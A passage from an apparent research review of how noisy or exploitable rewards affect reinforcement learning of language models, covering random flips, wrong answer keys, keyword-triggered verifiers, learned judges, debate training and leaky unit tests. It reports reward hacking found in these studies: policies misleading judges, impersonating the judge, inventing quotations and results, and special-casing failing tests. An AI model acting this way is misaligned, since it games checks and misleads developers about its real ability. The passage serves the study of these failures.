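Flipping rewards separately can create reward differences between equally correct outputs. Suppose a policy gives eight correct outputs to an easy problem. Their true rewards are equal, so the policy should learn nothing from them, and flipping all eight rewards together keeps them equal. If each reward flips separately with a probability of 10 per cent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one flips. When exactly one does, the output with the flipped reward gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is correct, and the other seven get +0.38.

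The signal is also weaker on hard problems, as it was with the lenient verifier in the earlier example. At a success rate of 1 per cent, separate flips leave only about 26 per cent of the signal's strength in large groups.

Lv and colleagues claim the opposite: flipping outputs separately only slows learning and barely affects the final result. They support this with an argument, not a direct comparison. Their algorithm also does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so each claim could be true for its own algorithm.

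With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's late scores stayed within 1 point of the clean run at every tested rate up to 20 per cent and were about 2 points lower at 30 per cent. They fell substantially at rates of 40 per cent and above. The uncertainty is larger than most of these differences. At 20 per cent, for example, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Part of the improvement may also come from formatting. Outputs without a proper code block received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues did not add noise to this penalty, so the format signal was reliable even in a run with 50 per cent flips.

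Gupta and Joshi credit the study with advising developers to prioritize precision, which means worrying more about false positives than false negatives. The study's current version says it does not establish that preference. In the relevant runs, one random decision determined whether the verifier misjudged all the passed tests in a group, and another determined whether it misjudged all the failed ones. If both errors occurred, every advantage reversed, and if only one did, all the rewards became equal and the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, so the experiment can't show which error is worse.

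### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

A *systematic* error depends on the problem or the output, as the errors of a wrong answer key do.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, began with the incorrect labels from *Spurious Rewards*, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. They checked 20 at random and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking software had not recognised a correct answer in an unusual form. They removed 16.4 per cent of the labels using GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and kept 12,769 problems.

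Some correct labels may remain. If the true share were 16.4 per cent, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels only about 1 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found no judge errors when they inspected a final sample of 100.

After this cleaning, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. In the original experiment by Shao and colleagues, the gap was 5.0 points. The losses on AIME and AMC were 10.0 and 8.5 points. Training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box, so there is no sign that the model learned anything from them beyond format.

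Zhu and Kang's conclusion that earlier findings of robustness are invalid is too strong. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels still beat the untrained model. Label quality is also irrelevant to coin-flip rewards, which use no labels.

The model trained on wrong labels also solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer problems than the untrained model when it had several attempts at each. In the programming experiment, whole-group flips at a rate of 40 per cent lowered Qwen3 8B's success rate on the first attempt from 0.814 to 0.756, but its success rate over 16 attempts matched that of the clean run. Unlike the wrong labels, the random flips seem to have made the model less reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

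One reason may be that the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. The model received 149 per cent more reward on them than on correct labels, and its outputs became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

They also tried random integers as answer keys, which differs from giving random rewards. An output hardly ever matches a random integer, so nearly every reward is 0, whereas a coin flip rewards half of all outputs. With random keys, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 per cent lower than the untrained model's.

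The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent. At 50 per cent, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, and none made a consistent difference. One, which corrects the reward for a known error rate, failed even with the true rate. The correction assumes that every problem has the same chance of error, but here the same half of the problems always had a wrong answer key.

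Finally, Zhu and Kang reversed the design by repairing a flawed signal. They took 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 372 of them and corrected them by hand. They then trained five large models on both versions and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original labels had between 5.7 and 12.1 per cent lower accuracy. Human mistakes can therefore reduce accuracy about as much as artificial ones.

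### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The wrong labels varied from problem to problem, so a model could not earn all the undeserved rewards with a single trick, as it could with an exploitable error.

Consider a verifier that accepts all correct answers but also any output that contains a certain keyword. The policy has two methods. When it works in ordinary language, it is right 20 per cent of the time. When it uses the other method, it writes the keyword and always gets the answer wrong. If neither method improves, the figures change as follows when the second method spreads:

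| Outputs with the keyword | Incorrect outputs accepted | *J* | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

At the start, the verifier looks almost perfect. But the keyword method always earns a reward of 1, while ordinary language earns 0.2 on average, so training favours the keyword. True accuracy falls throughout, even though *J* stays above zero until the keyword has taken over completely. The rule that a positive *J* leads to improvement holds only for random errors.

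Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this kind of experiment on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these problems and always knows the answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy and verifier errors throughout training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B both started with about 20 per cent correct and reached about 90 with a clean verifier. The table combines their results with accuracy figures from Gupta and Joshi, who give 85.6 per cent for the clean run they use as a comparison:

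| Error added to the correct verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |
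| A false positive that fires only half the time | Not exploited |

When rewarded for the keyword "Certainly", OLMo and Qwen mostly kept their normal reasoning and added a polite opening. Once nearly every output earned a reward, they had little left to learn from. When the keyword was "python", they wrote code followed by an invented result, which was usually wrong.

Shao and colleagues rewarded the same word, "python", and *raised* the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was good at predicting its code's output. The word is an invalid measure of correctness in both experiments, but the effect of rewarding it depends on the method each model associates with it.

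Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage*:

conditional advantage of a trigger = average correct advantage of the outputs that contain it

The correct advantage is the one a perfect verifier would give. In the first section's group of eight, it was +1.73 for correct outputs and −0.58 for incorrect ones. A phrase that appears in both correct outputs and two incorrect ones therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in incorrect outputs has one of −0.58.

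They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive advantage tended to produce a plateau, even when initially rare, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded and did no harm.

Those rare phrases may have stayed harmless by chance. Each training step used 256 outputs, so a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear about once in 400 steps, and the runs lasted 500 steps. By step 400, most answers would be correct, so an undeserved reward would give an output with the phrase little advantage over the other outputs in its group. The same error might do harm in a much longer run, or with a policy that explores more widely.

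A verifier with a lower error rate can produce worse results. The verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer caused a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the answer. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, particularly for OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on one side push the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

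The verifier that rejected English answers began with a false-negative rate near 1, so *J* was close to zero and the theory would predict almost no learning. But the models learned to avoid these rejections. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that fooled the language detector. The false-negative rate then dropped, and accuracy began to rise. *J* therefore rises during training when the policy can avoid the verifier's errors and falls when the policy can exploit them.

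Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the trigger remained, and the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The experiments used simple sums, two fairly small models and errors that the researchers designed to be easy to follow. They show that a small initial error rate doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but they don't measure how often real verifiers contain triggers like "python".

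### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The titles of the papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by pointing out that one team added random flips, while the other added wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes.

The group of eight outputs from the first section, with a correct answer of 12, makes the difference concrete:

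| Outputs | Correct key | All rewards flipped | Wrong key (15) | Random key (637) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ending in 12 | +1.73 | −1.73 | −1 | 0 |
| Four ending in 15 | −0.58 | +0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| One ending in 9, one in 20 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −1 | 0 |

On this one group, the flip does more harm than the wrong key because it pushes the policy harder away from the correct answer and rewards every wrong answer instead of just one. But random flips tend to cancel out. The same problem will probably receive correct rewards the next time it comes up, and a useful habit that one flip punishes will be rewarded on most other problems. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. If wrong keys come from the model's own errors, they may also strengthen one faulty habit across many problems.

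This explains why the two kinds of error behave so differently at high rates. Flipping half of the questions destroyed the signal in Lv's experiment, and flipping all of them would train the policy in reverse. The supposedly destructive errors are milder at these rates, since replacing *all* the labels with the model's wrong answers lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by about 10 points.

At lower error rates, the measured losses hardly conflict. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40 per cent of questions flipped and called the model robust. Zhu and Kang, who used a different Qwen model, measured a loss of a little over 3 points on the same benchmark with 50 per cent wrong labels and called the damage significant. At a 10 per cent error rate, Zhu and Kang's average loss of 1.5 points is no larger than the losses the programming experiment's wide intervals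 allow.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the trained model with. Lv and colleagues emphasise how far the model rose above its starting score, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it fell short of a model trained on an uncorrupted signal. A noisy signal can be enough to produce most of the gain, even if a correct one produces more.

This explanation resolves only part of the conflict, because random errors sometimes do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drift and no clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. Noisy rewards can also hurt performance outside the training task. In a study by Cai and colleagues, they reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science benchmark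 from 73.9 to 43.9.

The label "systematic" is not enough to predict the outcome either. Gupta and Joshi classify the wrong labels as errors that a policy can't exploit, because no trigger works on every problem. Yet Zhu and Kang's model earned far more reward from those labels than from correct ones by repeating its usual mistakes.

The choice of models limits all of these comparisons. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, which is a reason to test other families before treating any error rate as safe.

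## Training with judges and tests that make their own mistakes

The experimenters in the previous section could measure the errors they added because they also had a correct signal. Developers who want to improve a model's essays, legal advice or research plans usually don't have one, and they disagree about whether reinforcement learning can improve a model on tasks that no program can check.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a long time to complete but almost no time to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei considers a task trainable if people agree on what a good solution is and if a checker works within seconds, handles many solutions at once, gives verdicts that closely track quality,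 and can rank solutions by how good they are.

This report calls a signal valid when it closely tracks quality. Speed, scale and graded scores matter more for sufficiency, because they determine how many updates a developer can make and how much the rewards vary. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so past benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

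Those who disagree with Wei's law point out that learned judges already supply a usable reward. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and with reward models of human preferences for general requests. A judge doesn't have to be a better writer than the policy, just as many readers can recognise good fiction without being able to write it. The usual objection is that training improves the judge's scores, which may stop matching the quality of the output.

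Even tasks with automatic tests have parts that only a judge can assess. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code as well as pass the tests. The post adds that people can't judge an attempt quickly when it runs to millions of tokens.

Judges make more mistakes than rule-based checkers on tasks where both can be used. In a study by Cai and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. *J* is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. If the errors were random, the policy would still learn from the judge, but more slowly.

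### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied ordinary user requests, which have no answer key. In place of ground truth, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. By default, the reasoning judges were trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning.

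Each small judge supplied the reward for GRPO training of small Llama and Qwen policies, for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies ended with almost the highest possible score from the judge that had trained them. The researchers also had the reference judge score the policies on 1,000 held-out requests:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's reference score |
|---|---|---|
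| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.34 | Became very high |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, led to opposite results. The rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement above every other judge's in the table, but the policies trained with it still deteriorated. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline and raised the peak.

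In the successful runs, reference scores rose slowly at first, then climbed rapidly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to produce text that misleads judges. They inspected more than 100 outputs that followed the same strategy, and rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter it, without success.

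The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing pairs of outputs. On the creative-writing part, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy reached 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The Qwen policies did not match this result. High scores from two stronger judges were therefore poor evidence of the Llama policy's quality, although both judges had seemed suitable.

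Liu and colleagues found that policies earned high scores from the reference judge only when the small judges had been trained to imitate its reasoning. The small judges may have also learned to miss the same faults as the reference judge, so a policy that learned to mislead a small judge would mislead the reference judge too. That would explain why the reference judge could detect faults in the policies produced by judges trained only with reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

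### Why agreement on a fixed set can fail

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples from an existing dataset, none of which came from the policies they went on to train. Let *D*(*y*) be the share of such a set that consists of output *y*, and let *c*(*y*) be 1 if the judge is right about *y* and 0 if it is wrong. Then

agreement on the fixed set = Σ *D*(*y*)*c*(*y*)

agreement during training = Σ π(*y*)*c*(*y*)

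The judge, and therefore *c*, can stay the same while the policy π changes. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that the judge overrates. A type of output too rare to affect the first sum can then dominate the second, as happens when the judge has exploitable errors.

Agreement can also fall without any such exploit. A fixed set often mixes outputs from weak and strong models, whereas GRPO compares several outputs from one policy to the same prompt, which may be much closer in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of *s*, then

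correlation between score and quality = *s* / √(*s*² + 1)

The correlation is 0.89 in a varied set with *s* = 2 but only 0.45 within a group where *s* = 0.5, although the judge is equally precise in both.

Stronger policies also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier worked without a reference answer, and the share of wrong outputs it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. The study compared separate models rather than one policy during training, so the size of the effect in reinforcement learning is uncertain.

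The validity of majority-vote rewards can depend on how widely a policy's answers are spread. In one experiment with test-time reinforcement learning, only 37 per cent of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. When the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match even a wrong label, so they correctly receive 0. As the policy converges on a wrong majority answer, more of its outputs match that label and wrongly receive 1. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote training run by He and colleagues in which about 80 per cent of the rewards were correct at first. About 260 steps later, only 48 per cent were correct, although the policy was earning more reward.

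The decline isn't inevitable. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a judge checked medical answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent of prompts. A judge can apply a rubric accurately and still give an invalid reward if the rubric leaves out something that matters.

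Agreement on a fixed set is still informative when the differences are large. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one comparison, judges with 81 per cent accuracy or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92 per cent or more improved it. Smaller differences are less informative. Even the verifier xVerify, which was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, improved the policy by only 0.8 points more when used as the reward.

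### Strong verifiers, cheap verifiers and judges trained on the policy's outputs

How much a better judge helps also depends on the answers it has to check. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR mostly has short numerical answers. The Principia Collection, which they built, requires answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, which a model can write correctly in many ways. The last two columns give the model's average score across several benchmarks:

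| Verifier | Agreement with human labels (%) | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | none | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify, a set of rules | 5.95 | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a small specialised model | 82.74 | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24 | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The agreement figure for math-verify is misleadingly low because the test used only the 168 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and o3 was usually right. The three verifiers produced similar results on DeepScaleR, but on Principia only the strongest one produced a large gain, and general-verifier left the model worse than it started.

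Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. The DeepScaleR results limit that claim, because the same verifier worked well there. The damage on Principia was also uneven. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5 to 0.42, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 18.09 to 31.09. On the fixed test, general-verifier mainly erred by rejecting correct answers, which usually slows learning instead of reversing it, so the test results were of little use for predicting what happened in training.

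The same paper proposes training the judge on outputs from the policy it will later score. A language model first learns, through verifiable rewards, to reason about several outputs and compare them. Its comparisons then supply the reward for the policy. Aggarwal and colleagues report that this worked better than conventional reward models and rule-based verifiers on mathematics, physics and instruction following. A judge trained on the policy's own outputs also beat both a judge trained on other models' outputs and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was only prompted.

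We would expect this from the formula for agreement during training, since the judge learns from outputs that resemble those it will score. But the policy keeps changing in the second stage, so a judge trained beforehand may still become out of date.

The case for expensive verifiers is weaker in medicine, law and finance. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 11,000 hours of GPU time to compare verifiers on HealthBench and PRBench, two sets of professional tasks. The verifiers that agreed most with a frontier model's verdicts did not consistently train the best policies. Two inexpensive verifiers cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8 to 99.7 per cent, and the policies they trained scored within an average of 1 to 3 points of the best.

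The team selected those two choices after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. The reference judges were also frontier models, and Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to mislead a reference judge. Still, the finding doesn't contradict the results on Principia, where a wrong verdict about a matrix makes the entire reward wrong.

### Debate training

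Another approach gives the judge help as the policy changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to argue with itself. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a judge's scores.) The policy solves a problem as "Alice" and criticises the solution as "Bob". A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

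The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or critiques over a word limit. After training, users would see only Alice's solution, so Bob matters only for his effect on the reward.

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems came from competition-style mathematics, so the researchers could measure accuracy with an answer key that neither the judge nor the debating policy received. They compared debate with a run in which the judge saw only Alice's solution and another in which the answer key supplied the reward:

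| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63 | Declined |
| Judge with debate | 74.74 | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.30 | Levelled off |

Debate raised the peak by 2.11 points out of a possible 4.67, or about 45 per cent. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

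They tracked the judge's validity with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, then

MCC = *J* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)))

The MCC is also the share of its signal that GRPO keeps in large groups when errors are random. It is 0.46 in the earlier example, where the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.3. Kenton and colleagues used a different, proprietary algorithm, but a falling MCC still means that the reward is becoming less correlated with correctness.

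Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. Alice learned to declare problems flawed, use authoritative language and add commentary that impersonated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its parameters never changed. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Slower training may explain part of that stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge in the same number of steps. The higher peak is harder to attribute to slower training.

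Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A policy trained on this judge alone soon learned to fool it. Debate helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with an ordinary debate, although the weaker judge started with a lower MCC. They suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than its initial accuracy.

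Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote long critiques that won almost every time, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even within the limits, some critiques relied on capital letters and demands for a particular verdict. Against the weakened judge, Bob also invented quotations.

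When the researchers separately trained Bob with the answer key, he learned to classify solutions accurately, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So in this setting, the judge's response to arguments limited Bob more than his own ability to recognise mistakes did.

In concurrent work cited by Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found that debate increased accuracy but that the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. Wells's team used an easier dataset and a different policy. Neither team tested debate on tasks such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive nonsense from a good argument.

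### A judge of conceptual reasoning

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, covers a task of that kind, reasoning in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The judge reads a critique of an argument and predicts how highly a human expert would rate the critique.

The developers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings. They had it assign a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and used the average as its rating. They trained it to match a bell-shaped distribution centred on the expert's rating, so that near misses were penalized less than large errors. If they had trained it only on the average, it could have matched a rating of 0.5 by splitting its probability equally between 0 and 1.

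The main measure was weighted ranking error on held-out critiques. Fine-tuning reduced this error in all five train-test splits and closed about half the gap between the original model and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training reduced it further. In one split, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the data and to 0.0532 after twelve.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered very poor. In one test set, the original model scored 29 per cent of the poor critiques written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people at 0.9 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. After training, it scored none of them that high. The improvement persisted after paraphrasing, so it did not depend on the original wording.

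Nobody has yet trained a model against the judge, so it is not known whether doing so would produce a better reasoner. The developers call this a natural next step and expect the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The original model's errors show the problem on a small scale. Other judges had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, which mildly favoured critiques that judges overrate. Reinforcement learning would favour such critiques far more strongly and produce critiques unlike those in the test.

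The new judge's perfect result on poor critiques is also less reassuring than it looks, because the test included only 58 that models had written. If the judge overrated 5 per cent of all such critiques, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on a random sample of that size. A policy that learned to write the kinds of critique the judge overrates could then make those mistakes common.

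### Leaky unit tests

Tests written by programmers also make natural mistakes, usually by accepting a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how these mistakes affect training on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, while an extension called MBPP+ has about 105.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward. Both conditions used five random seeds and 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Before collecting the data, Zhang registered the main comparison and the largest difference that would count as negligible, 1.5 points.

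The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, the model trained with them finished 0.20 points behind the one trained with the stronger tests, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Both groups of runs improved on the original model. The weaker tests were therefore a less valid measure of working code but about as sufficient for improving the model's code.

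Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that 47.57 per cent were wrong. The original tests had therefore rewarded more than 1,300 faulty programs. In some of the remaining cases, the tests disagreed because of faults in the test suites rather than in the programs.

These mistakes differ from random flips because the same faulty program passes every time. But the policy didn't learn to produce more of the faulty programs that passed. Their frequency was already at its long-run level when training began, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. The kinds of faulty program that passed also differed from problem to problem, so no single habit could earn an undeserved reward everywhere, whereas the word "python" could in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues. Programs that worked still earned full reward.

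Zhang repeated the comparison on two other small models, and the held-out difference again stayed within the chosen margin. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger policy or a much longer run might exploit more of the errors in the reward. To predict which problems would give undeserved reward, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem before training and computed a leakiness score. The score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of undeserved reward each problem later gave.

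### What the reward leaves out

Training can change properties that the signal doesn't measure, even when the signal is right about the answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a policy for the languages of India against a judge that had learned from another model's preferences, without validating the judge against human preferences in those languages. Training brought gains, but the policy adhered less well to the requested language. The length of its hidden reasoning also drifted, because the judge's input did not include that reasoning.

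Adding verifiable rewards did not solve the problem, even when 30 per cent of the prompts used a binary verifier. One difficulty was that filtering reduced the verifier's share of the mixture. Suppose the algorithm discards 60 per cent of the verifier's groups because their rewards are identical, but keeps all the judge's groups. The verifier then supplies only 12 of every 82 remaining groups, or about 15 per cent. The developers recommend penalising a property such as length only when it falls outside a permitted range, rather than rewarding particular values within the range.

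An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shows that training can strengthen unwanted reasoning even when every answer it rewards is correct. The model received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, but the model could pass it dishonestly by *special-casing*, or returning the expected output for that particular input.

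The experimenters first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and it did so in 28 per cent of its solutions. They used a language-model judge and manual checks to discard every special-cased solution, and kept 146 honest ones with their written reasoning. They then trained the model to imitate these examples without the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased more often than the original. The rate fell when the experimenters left the instruction in the training prompts. The reasoning in the honest examples may explain the increase. Half of it mentioned the test cases and 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, even though the final code was honest. Imitation training makes every token in an accepted example more likely, so the model learned to think about the tests without being told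 to.

Suppose that, under an ordinary prompt, 10 per cent of a model's solutions begin with reasoning about how to satisfy the tests, and 40 per cent of those end in special-casing, for an overall rate of 4 per cent. If training raises the share of such reasoning to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 20 per cent, even though no training example contained a special case. But because the training examples end in honest solutions, training also makes that reasoning less likely to end in special-casing. Whether the overall rate rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

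This could explain why the same data had different effects on other models. It increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased often and so had more to learn from the honest endings. In every model, the special-casing rate was higher than when the instruction stayed in the training prompts.

The labels were valid for the answers but not for the reasons behind them. They correctly identified honest code, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the problem. RLVR has the same gap when the verifier checks only the final answer, because GRPO gives the whole output the same advantage.

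The experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and its unusual change of prompt made the mismatch larger than ordinary training might. The experimenters doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models exploit tests today. They also did not train on the code alone, which would have shown whether the effect depends on the written reasoning or comes partly from the honest programs.

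## Whether a higher score is a gain in capability

A claim that a signal was sufficient is only as reliable as the test that measured the gain. A test can be as invalid as a reward, and the two often share code. If a verifier accepts answers only in a certain form, training teaches the model that form, which raises its score on a test that uses the same verifier even if the model is no better at mathematics.

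### Learning where to put the answer

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* includes counts detailed enough to distinguish a gain in capability from a higher score alone. The model scored 51.00 per cent on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, before reinforcement learning and 85.80 per cent after 40 steps of GRPO. The mathematics reward in training came from a verifier that looked for the final answer in a box.

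The score splits into two parts:

accuracy = *s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Here *s* is the share of outputs with a boxed answer, *b* is the accuracy of those outputs, and *u* is the accuracy of the rest. Before training, 2,761 of the 5,000 outputs had a boxed answer (*s* = 55.2 per cent), and 2,516 of those were correct (*b* = 91.1 per cent). Only 34 of the other 2,239 outputs were correct (*u* = 1.5 per cent).

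If *s* rises to 92 per cent, roughly its level after training, and *b* and *u* stay the same, the formula gives 0.92 × 0.911 + 0.08 × 0.015, or about 84 per cent. Boxing more answers therefore accounts for about 33 of the 34.8 points. The developers put the share at 94 per cent and note that the accuracy of boxed answers barely changed.

The exact share depends on what counts as a boxed answer. These figures ignore boxes inside the model's reasoning. Counting them adds 150 boxed outputs before training, none of them correct. This lowers *b* to 86.4 per cent and leaves more room for real improvement. Boxing then explains between 81 and 83 per cent of the gain.

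The calculation also assumes that the model would have been right about 91 per cent of the time on problems where it gave no boxed answer. It might have left out the box because it was stuck. That probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the model already scored 72.92 per cent on AIME 2025, a much harder test, before reinforcement learning, and training added only 1.46 points there.

A change of convention can also lower a score. On XQuAD-Indic, which tests reading comprehension in Indian languages, the same training raised the share of answers in English from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent, and the model's score fell from 36.51 to 17.19. The few answers still in the requested script were better than before, although they may have been answers to easier questions. Someone who asks a question in Hindi may reasonably count an English answer as a failure, but hardly anyone needs an answer to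 be boxed. Whether following a convention counts as part of the capability therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure.

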